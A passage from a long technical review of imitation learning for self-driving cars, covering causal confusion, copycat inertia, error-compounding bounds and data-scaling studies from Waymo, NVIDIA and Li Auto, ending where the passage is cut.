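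Their comparison of eight driving systems also shows why it helps to report failures separately. The system that best avoided collisions in NAVSIM ranked only fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for being too slow. Across the eight systems, the closed-loop score correlated much more strongly with progress in NAVSIM than with collision avoidance (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45).

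The simulation tests for some spurious cues better than others. Once the network has driven for more than 5 seconds, its entire recent history comes from its own driving, so the effects of copying its past behaviour show up in the simulation. But where the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements, the car in the next lane still pulls away when it did on the road. A network that moves whenever that car does and ignores the traffic light could do well.

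### Why earlier studies found the opposite

Several earlier studies found that models with better open-loop scores did not drive better, and some found that they drove worse. Baniodeh and colleagues reply that these studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective, any of which could explain the mismatch. Their study keeps the architecture and objective fixed and changes only the scale. They find that open-loop results predict closed-loop results well within this one family of networks.

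This is a fair criticism of comparisons between unrelated systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the eight systems in their study differ in their sensors and training data as well as their planning methods. Guan and colleagues recommend testing both on real recordings and in a simulation where other road users react, and Waymo's study also comes close to that standard.

The reply is less convincing for two of the studies that the paper cites, because both include controlled comparisons. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple network on nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving with its own simulator. Adding two seconds of the car's past motion to the network's input raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 out of 100 but lowered its closed-loop score from 50 to 34. The same addition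 had little effect when the network also received the centre line of its route, raising the open-loop score from 85 to 86 and lowering the closed-loop score from 53 to 50.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, found a larger effect with a more capable network that also received the map, the route and the surrounding traffic. They kept the basic design and the training data the same and changed what the network knew about its own motion:

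| What the network received about its own car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 |
| The same, plus speed, acceleration and steering | 88.5 | 83.3 |

Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the other traffic in this version of the test repeats its recorded movements. The network with the best open-loop score had by far the worst closed-loop score, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the copycat problem is the reason. They tried hiding the speed, acceleration and steering values at random during training so the network could not depend on them. In a repeat of the last comparison, this raised the closed-loop score from 83.2 to 86.5 and slightly lowered the open-loop score. Differences in architecture, size or objective can't easily explain this pattern.

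Waymo's result is consistent with the nuPlan result, because scaling up a network with fixed inputs can improve both scores even if adding the car's past motion to those inputs improves one and harms the other. Every network in Waymo's study receives 5 seconds of past motion, so the study shows that such networks improve with scale but not how well they would have driven without it. The effect of adding past motion might also shrink with more data, since Waymo's dataset is about 340 times the size of nuPlan's. Researchers could test this by training the same series of networks again without past motion. If the networks with past motion drove worse at small scale but caught up as computation grew, that would be strong evidence that scale reduces copying.

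### The paper's claim and the company's

Baniodeh and colleagues regard the power law for training loss as established, but say their range of computing budgets is too narrow to show that closed-loop driving scores follow one too. Their study covers a little more than two orders of magnitude, whereas a language-model study they cite as a precedent found its power law over seven.

The constant Kη is another reason not to extrapolate. If it were equal to 40 failures in the test set, for example, no amount of computation would bring the total below 40, and those 40 could include every case of inertia. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the results of behaviour cloning level off after about 20,000 scenes, and compares this pattern to Waymo's.

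Waymo's blog post on the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, is bolder. It calls the closed-loop result the first indication that more training data and computation can improve "real-world AV performance", and says developers can begin to "know with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance. But the caption under the post's chart describes the result as planning performance "in closed-loop simulation", as does the paper, which reports no road tests.

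The simulation uses recordings of real traffic, so the result may well carry over to the road to some extent. But the simulated car is given a clean list of road users and traffic lights, while a car on the road also has to cope with its perception system's errors. The blog also mentions data and computation together, as though the study had shown that each helps on its own.

Waymo's robotaxis use a different system from the one in the study, so their success can't show whether fleet-scale data cures causal confusion. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that processes camera, lidar and radar data and also learns through reinforcement learning in simulation. The company trains large models and uses them to train smaller ones that can run in the car, where a separate validation layer checks each planned path. Waymo also trains on its fully autonomous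 driving, which the study excluded and which now covers far more miles than its manual driving.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) repeats that the company benefits from "the same scaling laws" as large language models. It also says that replaying recorded data is insufficient for testing, because the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. This is compatible with the scaling study's finding that open-loop results are a good guide to driving. Prediction error may be enough to choose between a smaller and a larger version of the same network, even if it can't show whether the chosen one will pull away when the light turns green.

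## The case that more recorded driving is not enough

Unlimited recordings could, in principle, produce a model that drives exactly as the recorded drivers do, but only under three conditions, and the case against relying on recordings is that real driving violates all of them. The model's input must include everything the drivers acted on, training must find the best solution in a network large enough to represent it, and the recordings must cover every situation the model will meet.

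### When unlimited recordings suffice

Call the model's input X and the driver's action A. For each input x, p(a | x) is the probability that a recorded driver takes action a, and q(a | x) is the probability the network gives to that action. With unlimited recordings, the average cross-entropy loss has two parts:

average loss = H(A | X) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

H(A | X) measures how unpredictable the drivers' actions remain once the input is known, and no network can reduce it. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the drivers'. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. A network trained to the minimum therefore matches the drivers' probabilities on every input in the recordings.

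Now divide the input into s, the things the driver acts on, and c, everything else. Once s is fixed, c makes no difference to the driver, so

q(a | s, c) = p(a | s, c) = p(a | s)

and the spurious cue drops out. In the example of the dashboard brake light, the recordings include moments when a pedestrian has stepped out and the light is still off. A perfectly trained network would get those moments right too, and to do so it would have to respond to the pedestrian.

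In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) used this result to argue against de Haan and colleagues, who had described the previous state and action as a confounder (a common cause that makes two things go together). They replied that the recordings contain both, so no hidden cause misleads the model. They attributed the model's errors to limited data, or to a network that can't represent the expert's behaviour, and said that covariate shift then makes the errors worse.

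Spencer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Aurora, also trained networks on 25 expert demonstrations for each of several standard control tasks. In Hopper, behaviour cloning scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554, and in HalfCheetah it slightly beat the expert. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had reported weak results, and got reasonable results by using stronger optimisation and other kinds of network. They took this as a sign that the tasks were too easy, because a network could imitate the expert almost without error, which is much harder on a busy street.

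### Causes that the sensors miss

Suppose a lorry again hides the traffic light from the cameras but not from the driver, this time at every stop in the invented log, and nothing else in view reveals the light's colour. If the model also receives the driver's previous action, its best prediction after a frame of braking is a 99.5% probability of "brake". A log 10,000 times as long would not change that figure.

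A model that always takes the most probable action never leaves the first stop. If it instead sampled actions from its learned probabilities, it would wait 20 seconds on average, but when it left would not depend on the light. It would pull away while the light was still red at 63% of stops.

The 99.5% accurately describes what drivers do, but it is a poor guide for the model because the driver's earlier braking shows that the light was red but doesn't keep her there. If an instructor with dual controls held the brake for a moment after the light changed, the driver would still set off as soon as she could. Here p(A | X) and p(A | do(X)) differ, and Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause would make a cloned model perform poorly even with infinite data. Samsami and colleagues, who try to identify the causes of a driver's speed from recordings, similarly acknowledge that their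 method is certain to find the true causes only if the recordings include every variable that may influence the speed.

Better sensors can capture more of the causes of a driver's actions, but some causes are never visible to a camera. A passenger may have asked the driver to wait, or the driver may remember that the school on the corner lets out at three. If she has already decided to let an oncoming van go first, her previous action is a useful clue to that decision, and a car that ignored its own recent past might keep switching between yielding and going. Spencer and colleagues note that smooth control often depends on past actions. Engineers therefore can't assume that deleting the car's history is safe, even though it helped in the nuPlan tests.

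### Situations that no driver recorded

Even if nothing is hidden, a model that occasionally makes mistakes will reach situations that are rare or absent in the recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that demonstrations contain the expert's own imperfections, so even a perfect copy may fall short of what the expert intended.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the driving time. Suppose a model disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and then drives for T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost, then

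J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square comes from the worst case, in which one mistake takes the model somewhere unfamiliar and it is wrong at every step from then on. A first mistake at step 1 means T wrong steps, one at step 2 means T − 1, and so on. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most εT(T + 1)/2, which is within the bound.

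The copying model in the invented log is wrong in 0.1% of frames in an open-loop test, or 0.6 frames a minute. The bound grows with the square of driving time, so if each wrong frame counts as one error, it allows up to 90 errors in half a minute of closed-loop driving and 360 in a full minute.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that errors can actually grow this fast. They cite the example of a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training, it always receives the correct previous item. In use, it receives its own previous output instead, and its expected number of mistakes becomes

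T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With ε at 0.1% and T at 600, this comes to about 126 mistakes. The formula fits a model that chooses between two outputs and, after one slip, stays on the wrong one until another slip happens to correct it. A copying car similarly keeps braking because it has just braked.

The bound doesn't show that data is useless, since more data can reduce ε. But for a trip ten times as long, ε has to fall to a hundredth of its value just to keep the bound the same. Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound for a model whose error is ε in the situations it gets into itself:

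J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, so the limit for a minute of driving falls from 360 wrong frames to 0.6. To train such a model, though, somebody has to let it drive and find out what the expert would have done in the situations it reaches. Recordings of ordinary human driving don't contain that information.

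According to Spencer and colleagues, how far a company can get with recorded driving alone depends on whether the network can represent the expert's behaviour and whether the expert visits every situation the model will get into. If the network can represent the behaviour, they call the problem "easy" and recommend collecting as much data as possible. If it can't, and the expert never visits some of the model's situations, they call the problem "hard", and errors that grow with the square of the number of time steps (T²) are unavoidable unless the expert can correct the model.

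Between these is what they call the "Goldilocks" case, in which the network can't match the expert perfectly but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. If no situation is more than C times as common in the model's driving as in the expert's, then

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

If drivers spend 0.2% of their time stopped at a light that has been green for over three seconds, and the model spends 10% of its time there, C is at least 50. If no other situation has a higher ratio, the bound on wrong frames in a minute of driving drops from 360 to 30. Recording twice as many hours of the same driving doesn't change C, because the time at missed green lights doubles along with everything else. C would be lower for a fleet whose drivers missed green lights more often.

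Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems are of the Goldilocks kind. Their remedy, ALICE, needs a simulator but nothing new from the expert. It runs the model in the simulator to see which situations the model gets into. One version then gives more weight to recordings of situations that the model encounters more often than the expert did.

### Why training may settle for the easy rule

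Even if nothing is hidden and the recordings cover everything, training still has to find the best solution, which it does through many small changes that reduce the average loss. In the stationary frames of the invented log, a network that assigns equal probability to "stay" and "go" has a loss of 0.693 per frame. Copying the previous action with 99.5% confidence reduces this to 0.031, and reading the traffic light perfectly would reduce it to zero. Copying therefore achieves 95% of the possible improvement, and reading the light would add the remaining 5%.

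These percentages are the same for a log of any length, because one stationary frame in 200 is always a start. Averaged over all frames, moving or stationary, learning to read the light reduces the loss by 0.0063 per frame. If the network's other errors, such as those in steering or following distance, add 0.5 per frame, learning to read the light would reduce the total loss by just over 1%. A network with limited capacity or training time may reduce its loss more by improving something else.

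With enough capacity and training, a network would eventually make that last improvement too. A hidden cause is a more fundamental obstacle than the easy rule because it would remain even after perfect training.

### Ten hours of driving against a hundred

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues measured how the driving of a car trained to imitate an expert changes as the amount of recorded driving grows. The expert was a program in the CARLA simulator that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. They collected more than 400 hours of its driving and kept 100, all from one small town in four kinds of weather. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, then tested them in that town and a second one, in familiar and new weather and with different amounts of traffic. A trip failed if the car crashed or ran out of time.

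In most conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours did best. The proportion of trips that failed through inertia, with the car still and not using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out, rose with the amount of data. The difference between 10 and 100 hours was especially large in the second town in new weather:

| Result in the second town, new weather | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
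| Trips completed, empty roads | 91% | 55% |
| Trips out of time, empty roads | 4% | 42% |
| Trips completed, regular traffic | 57% | 43% |
| Trips out of time, regular traffic | 6% | 28% |
| Traffic lights crossed on red, empty roads | 64% | 78% |

On empty roads, cars completed fewer trips only because more of them ran out of time; collisions became slightly rarer. Greater caution probably doesn't explain the timeouts, because the car trained on 100 hours also ran more red lights. Trouble responding to lights in unfamiliar surroundings could explain both faults. In the training town, the extra data reduced red-light crossings from 47% to 27%, so the network had learned something about traffic lights, but that learning didn't carry over to the new conditions.

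The numbers in the table appear to come from one trained network for each amount of data, and the same study found that networks differing only in their random seed could drive very differently. In familiar weather, the network trained on 100 hours did better in the second town, completing 72% of trips on empty roads against 66%. The inertia result is more reliable. It also appeared in the average of four training runs for networks that had not first been trained on general photographs, although those networks completed the most trips when trained on 100 hours.

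Codevilla and colleagues' explanation is close to the constant-ratio argument. They argue that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, and that performance can get worse as a dataset grows if it adds variety too slowly relative to these behaviours. Their training town had only 2.9 km of road. At an average of 15 km/h, 100 hours of driving would cover 1,500 km, or every stretch of road about 500 times. An eight-layer network trained on this data learned only the parts where the expert stood still at traffic lights. A 34-layer network did better than both this network and a 50-layer one.

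Codevilla and colleagues showed that adding hours of driving from one small town can make inertia worse. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because it is weak evidence about a fleet that drives in thousands of towns. The dataset in Waymo's scaling study is about 4,500 times as large as theirs and comes from several cities.

### With no limit on data

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, examined whether such problems disappear when data is effectively unlimited, although they used a simulated robot arm instead of a car. They wrote programs that mimic features of human demonstrations, such as smooth movements and occasional mistakes. The programs generate up to 200,000 steps a second, so a network can keep training on new examples.

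Networks that also received the previous 24 states predicted the demonstrations better but could perform the task worse. Overfitting can't explain this, because every example was new. Park and Levine suggest that the networks may have copied the previous action, or that a larger input makes covariate shift more harmful, but they leave the question open. The programs also follow randomly chosen plans that may not be apparent from a single state, so the network may have been missing a cause, like a driver's unspoken decision to let the van go first.

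In another experiment, Park and Levine gave the networks identical information but changed the scale of some inputs, for example by making the position coordinates ten times larger or smaller. The networks' training and validation errors were almost the same, but their performance differed substantially. Even unlimited data did not determine how the networks would behave in situations outside the demonstrations.

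Park and Levine's results also suggest that a lack of variety, Codevilla and colleagues' explanation, may not be the only reason extra data can hurt. In one task, networks trained on 10,000 demonstrations slightly outperformed those trained on 50,000, even though both sets came from the same source. Networks four times as large showed the same pattern.

### What variety can repair

Tesla and Wayve can reply that a fleet adds variety as well as hours. This reply is strongest against the easy rule of copying. With stops of 20 frames instead of 200, copying would achieve only 71% of the possible improvement in stationary frames, leaving 29% for the cues that prompt the driver to go. Reweighting existing recordings has a similar effect.

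Variety helps less with the model's own mistakes. Millions of cars will record people drifting towards the kerb, braking late or daydreaming at a green light, and then recovering. That reduces C, but people don't make all the mistakes a model makes. Few drivers sit through an entire green phase with an empty road ahead, so a car with inertia soon reaches a situation with hardly any human examples. A supervising driver who takes over at that point provides an example, but only because the model was driving, so that data goes beyond recorded human driving.

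More varied driving data cannot add a cause that is missing from the network's input, though the network may learn from it to use other clues. For example, when a lorry hides the traffic light, cross traffic coming to a halt suggests that the light is about to change, and a network trained on many junctions could learn this. When the input contains no such clue, as when a passenger asks the driver to wait, the driver's previous action may remain the best predictor of the next one, however much data the network is trained on.

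Researchers could tell some of these explanations apart by tracking how often cars stall as a fleet grows. If hidden causes explain the stalls, the stall rate should level off even as the company adds more hours of driving, then fall when engineers add a sensor or give the network a longer memory. If the easy rule explains them, the rate should fall when engineers change the mix of clips, even with the same total hours.

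## Whether closed-loop driving keeps improving as data grows

Two studies, one at NVIDIA and one at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, come close to tracking a growing fleet in this way. Each trained one network design on increasing amounts of recorded driving, then tested the trained networks driving in simulation. Open-loop error kept falling in both studies, but closed-loop driving stopped improving early in the NVIDIA study. In the Li Auto study, some aspects of closed-loop driving kept improving, while others improved more slowly or fluctuated.

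### NVIDIA's plateau at one kilometre

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used more than 8,000 hours of NVIDIA's driving recordings from over ten countries. Its ten training sets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, and each contained all of the previous set plus an equal amount of new data. The test roads were in different areas from the training roads.

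Most of the networks received a single front-camera image, an instruction about the next turn or lane change, and the car's speed, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration is changing). From these they predicted the car's path over the next 3 seconds. The researchers deliberately left out history because it can "overwhelmingly indicate future states". That makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out. If a car is slowing sharply, its driver is almost certainly braking, so the acceleration figure indicates her last pedal action, though it reveals much less about her steering.

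In open-loop tests, the predicted path ended an average of 0.936 metres from the recorded one after training on 4,096 hours of data, and 0.912 metres after training on 8,192 hours, a 2.6% reduction. From a fitted curve, Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing the error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000.

The amount of data needed rises so steeply because the curve, like Waymo's, includes a constant that more data can't reduce. At 8,192 hours the constant already makes up about 93% of the error, so even unlimited driving data would cut the error by less than 7%. The estimate may also be too optimistic, because a curve fitted to the sets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would reach the error that took 8,192.

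For a company with millions of cars, 273,000 hours isn't much. Tesla's fleet drives that in about an hour and a half, by Elluswamy's estimate of 500 years of driving a day. The constant is a bigger obstacle than collecting the hours, and it depends partly on the network. A version with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million needed about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best error. The 273,000-hour figure therefore applies to one small network and is little guide to what a larger one could learn from the same fleet.

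The researchers ran the closed-loop test of their networks in DRIVE Sim, NVIDIA's simulator, on two stretches of highway with little traffic. They measured how far each car drove, on average, before it left the drivable area. The distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about 1 km. At 100 km/h, such a car would run off the road about every 36 seconds. Altering the training images to resemble the simulator's didn't help, and neither did a larger planning module.

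The plateau is more surprising because the cars mainly had to stay in lane. Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of the recordings, and its open-loop error fell faster with more data than the error for turns or lane changes. If plentiful recordings were enough to produce good driving, they should have been enough for lane keeping.

Causal confusion may have little to do with the plateau, though. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift, which fits the fact that the cars failed by leaving the road. This test also wouldn't detect inertia, because an almost empty highway gives a car little reason to stop, and a car that never moved would never leave the road.

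### Li Auto's five scores

Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2024), at Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gathered about 4 million demonstrations, or 30,000 hours of driving, for *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their network receives images from seven cameras, lidar (laser scanner) data, 2 seconds of history, the car's own motion, the route and the state of the traffic lights. They trained it on sets ranging from 10,000 demonstrations to the full 4 million.

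In open-loop tests, the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths followed a power law:

error ∝ (number of demonstrations)^−0.188

Ten times the data cuts the error by about 35%, since 10^−0.188 is about 0.65. Over the full 400-fold range of data, the curve implies a cut of about two-thirds.

For the closed-loop test, the researchers rebuilt 100 recorded scenes in three dimensions, so a simulator could show the network what its cameras would see from a new position. They scored the driving on safety, comfort, obedience to traffic rules, efficiency and navigation. In the current version of the paper, efficiency and navigation rise steadily with more data. Gains in safety and comfort slow somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations (about 1,500 to 5,000 hours), and the traffic-rule score is unstable. In an earlier version, gains in nearly all the scores slowed at about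 2 million demonstrations, so the exact point of the slowdown is uncertain.

The steady rise in efficiency is evidence against growing inertia. Codevilla and colleagues had found that more data from one small town made cars more likely to stay stopped. If the same had happened here, cars would have sat through more green lights as the data grew, and efficiency should have fallen. But the rise doesn't prove that inertia shrank, because a car could also become more efficient by driving faster between stops or by pulling away more readily whatever color the light is.

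Zheng and colleagues blame causal confusion for the unstable rule score, but they didn't test for it, for instance by changing only the car's own speed in the input. The instability could also be due to chance. If a network broke a rule in 20 of the 100 scenes, chance in which scenes were chosen would typically shift that number by about four.

The total score gives safety and efficiency a weight of 25% each, rules 20%, and comfort and navigation 15% each. If a network gained 10 points for efficiency by pulling away more readily, but lost 10 for rules by sometimes starting at a red light, its total would still rise by half a point.

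The researchers also tested whether it matters which demonstrations a company adds. They kept the set at 2 million demonstrations and increased the share of two rare scene types that the network handled badly. They describe the first increase as a doubling that improved planning by 9.7% to 16.9%, but their table shows that one type grew by 45% and the other by 131%, and that the improvement is in open-loop error.

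Even so, the targeted demonstrations were very efficient. Demonstrations of one type of scene, apparently joining a main road from a side road, grew by 131%, from 643 to 1,485, and the error on that type fell by 16.9%. According to the power law, cutting the average error by that much would take about 2.7 times as many demonstrations overall. That is some 3.4 million more, compared with 842 targeted ones, though the extra millions would also improve other types of scene. The result supports Tesla's practice of selecting instructive clips, but it is an open-loop result, so it doesn't show that such clips prevent stalls.

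In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues left two types of scene out of training, one of which was waiting to turn. A network trained on 50,000 demonstrations predicted these scenes worse than similar ones it had trained on, but with 2 million demonstrations the gap was much smaller. They conclude that the network had learned to combine skills, in this case turning and queuing at red lights. For waiting to turn, the evidence is weak, because a network that always stays put when stationary would also predict most of a wait correctly.

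### Three studies side by side

Waymo's study differs from the other two in nearly every respect that could affect the result:

| | Naumann and colleagues (NVIDIA) | Zheng and colleagues (Li Auto) | Baniodeh and colleagues (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Camera images | Camera images, lidar, traffic-light states | Lists of road users, road shape, traffic-light states |
| History | None, but current speed, acceleration and jerk | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
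| What grew | Data, 512-fold | Data, 400-fold | Model size and number of examples together |
| Simulator | Two highway scenes, computer-generated images | 100 real scenes, reconstructed images | Recorded traffic, partly reactive, no images |
| Measure | Distance before leaving the road | Five scores and a weighted total | Collisions, or far more or less progress than the human driver |
| Outcome | No gain after 256 hours | Two scores rise steadily, two slow down, one is unstable | Failures keep falling, towards a constant |

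Some later papers obscure this disagreement. Baniodeh and colleagues write that Zheng and colleagues, in the Li Auto paper, demonstrated a power law "through both open- and closed-loop evaluations". According to that paper's current abstract, the power law does not hold in closed loop. The earlier abstract did not distinguish between the two kinds of evaluation, which may explain the mistake, but the main text of that version described the closed-loop results as significantly different from the open-loop ones. The mistake makes a study that partly conflicts with Waymo's appear to confirm it.

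*DriveVLA-W0* (2025) contains a similar mistake about NVIDIA's study. It states that Naumann and colleagues found roughly log-linear gains in closed-loop driving, meaning about the same gain for each doubling of the data, but they reported a plateau after the fifth of their ten datasets.

### Why the results differ

Model size is one possible explanation. Waymo's networks grew faster than its number of training examples, which increased far less than in the other two studies. Larger networks may therefore account for much of Waymo's improvement. Li Auto apparently kept its network the same size, and its scores might have continued to rise with a larger one.

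Network size is a less convincing explanation for NVIDIA's plateau. The company's networks had 18 to 32 million parameters, well within the range that Waymo tested, and enlarging the planning module didn't end the plateau. Size can help in other settings. In *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), a network with 8 billion parameters left the road in 27% of simulated drives, compared with 34% for one with 4 billion, although neither had trained in that simulator.

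The simulator may have limited NVIDIA's results more than Waymo's or Li Auto's. NVIDIA trained its networks on real images but tested them on computer-generated ones. If the networks misjudged the position of a lane marking in the generated images, training on more real recordings might not correct the error. Waymo's networks couldn't have this problem because they receive no images. Li Auto's reconstructed scenes are closer to its training images, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their closed-loop and open-loop test conditions don't fully match.

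Two highway scenes are also a very small sample. If each had a difficult bend about a kilometre from the start, every network might fail there, and the average distance would stay near 1 km even if the better networks drove more smoothly up to the bend. The paper doesn't report where the cars left the road. Waymo chose a varied set of scenes, so no single bend could dominate its results.

Waymo's single count of failures could also be hiding a mixture like Li Auto's, with collisions levelling off while the other failures keep falling.

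Given these differences, NVIDIA's plateau is weak evidence that fleets are running out of useful data. Li Auto's result is harder to dismiss because the study used more varied scenes and reported several aspects of driving separately. But both datasets are much smaller than Waymo's, which is about 15 times as large as Li Auto's.

### Newer studies

A study from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics suggests another explanation: some planners make better use of additional data than others. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate an expert program in CARLA and tested them on 220 short routes. Improvement slowed after about 8,000 scenes with a planner that calculates a single plan by regression. They saw no sign of levelling off with a diffusion planner, which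 starts from random noise and refines it into one of several plausible plans.

Averaging may explain the difference. Suppose that in otherwise identical recordings, half the drivers stay at a junction for the next few seconds and the other half travel 24 metres. A network that minimises the average squared error with a single plan will output 12 metres, which none of the drivers did. More recordings only make the estimate of that average more precise. A diffusion planner can produce either a plan to stay or a plan to travel the 24 metres.

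This fits the larger pattern. The NVIDIA network also outputs a single path, and Zheng and colleagues list their reliance on "mean regression" as a limitation, whereas Waymo's networks sample from a range of possible futures. But averaging doesn't explain NVIDIA's plateau very well, because there is usually only one sensible path on an almost empty highway.

Holtz and colleagues also used scenes that differ from ordinary fleet data. They split long routes into short ones, each built around a single event, and repeated the rare events more often. Eight thousand such scenes contain far more decisions than the same number of clips from commuters' cars, so the lack of a plateau may depend on that selection.

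The same study gives an example of apparent causal confusion that did not show up in open-loop tests. The network converts its camera images into a grid of features seen from above. When Holtz and colleagues trimmed and compressed this grid from 10,000 cells to 375 before passing it to the planner, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 36% to 57%, while the open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. With the full grid, the planner had given a lot of weight to distant, hidden or irrelevant places, which they interpret as a reliance on memorised landmarks. Hiding the edges of the full grid without retraining the network raised success from 36% to 41%. This small gain supports their interpretation because it shows that information from the edges was making the driving worse.

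Other recent experiments added simulated driving. *SimScale* (2025) increased the simulated data while keeping the amount of real driving fixed, and the benefit depended on the planner and the labels. With labels that only showed how to recover from an error, improvement levelled off earlier than with labels from a separate planning program, and performance sometimes fell. In *DriveZero* (2026), a network imitates a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, and adding simulated scenes from SimScale improved the network's closed-loop driving. Both studies indicate that some kinds of additional data keep helping, but that data didn't come from human drivers on real roads.

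Further open-loop training can make a network safer by one measure but also more hesitant. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that such training raised one network's collision-free rate from 0.559 to 0.740, but in comparison scenes the network braked unnecessarily more often and made less progress. Another network in the paper initially had a perfect collision-free score on recorded scenes only because it barely moved.

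The most relevant recent case of stalling is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose vision encoder was trained on large-scale recordings of real driving. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released model in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real scenes. The model often stalled and on average completed only 22% of its route. It had no route input and couldn't turn at junctions, which must account for part of that result. But Gao and colleagues also observed that its planned speed tended to fall towards zero when it controlled the car.

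They then trained the model further and tested it in AlpaSim, another simulator with reconstructed scenes. The released version scored zero in 247 of 433 scenes because it crashed, left the road or strayed from its route. Training on recorded human driving, with a route input added, reduced the number of zero scores to 91. However, training for longer on these recordings produced the lowest open-loop error but also the most at-fault failures. When the training also included situations the model had got itself into, the number of zero scores fell to about 35.

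In HUGSIM, this final version completed 54% of its route on average. The researchers had left the vision encoder unchanged, so poor images alone can't explain why the original did so badly. Some of the stalling probably arose in the layers that turn camera input into a plan. Those layers receive about a second and a half of video, long enough to show that the car is slowing down. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether the model kept slowing because it was already slowing.

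## Whether models trained on more data still rely on the wrong cues

To find out whether openpilot's model planned to slow down because the car was already slowing, someone would have to change only the motion in its input and see whether the plan changed. A driving score can't show this, because two models with the same score may rely on different cues.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, define formally what such a test looks for. They divide the factors behind the model's input into those that matter for the right action, S, and all the others, T. A model π that receives the observation o is robust if

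P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t)) = P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t′))

for any values s, t and t′. In words, changing only what shouldn't matter leaves the model's action the same. As they point out, a model that always outputs the same action also meets this definition. A researcher therefore has to change a real cause as well, such as the colour of the traffic light, and check that the action does change.

### Blank cameras and false speeds

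*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The test replaced every camera image with a blank one for VAD, a planner that receives both images and the car's own motion. VAD could no longer detect any objects, but the average distance between its planned path and the recorded one rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. A simple network without cameras, given only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a navigation command, had an average error of 0.35 metres.

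The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so continuing at the same speed is usually right. The images still helped VAD stay on the road. With blank images, 3.71% of its planned paths hit the kerb, up from 2.47%.

Li and colleagues then kept the images the same but gave VAD a false speed. Halving the speed raised VAD's error to 3.19 metres. Part of the change in its plan is correct, since a car at half the speed can't cover the same distance in 3 seconds. When the speed was set to zero, VAD planned to stay almost still, even though the drivers in most of these recordings were moving. This is close to a direct test for inertia, although a moving car's images combined with a speed of zero are an unusual input.

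Planners gain less from relying on the car's own motion in newer benchmarks. According to *Driving on Memory*, NAVSIM's designers removed scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed constant, and a planner that receives only the car's motion and a navigation command now scores 66 out of 100, against about 94 for the best camera-based planners. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA, starts every route from a standstill, so the initial speed provides no information, and a motion-only network completed none of the routes.

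*Driving on Memory* then showed another way to score well. It replaced a planner's current camera images with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot, which show the road but not the present traffic or traffic lights. After retraining, this planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for the original. When it stopped correctly at a red light or a crossing, the recorded driver had usually already begun to brake, and the planner continued braking. On Bench2Drive, it completed only 9.5% of routes, compared with 30.5% with cameras.

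This result shows that a planner can score highly on NAVSIM without current images of the traffic light, so a NAVSIM score that rises with more training data is weak evidence that copying has declined. The result doesn't show that the original planner copies the driver's braking, because the researchers retrained it to work without current images. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out a different weakness in Bench2Drive, whose controller steers towards a target point on the route and can overrule the model's own steering.

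### Deleting the vehicles that don't matter

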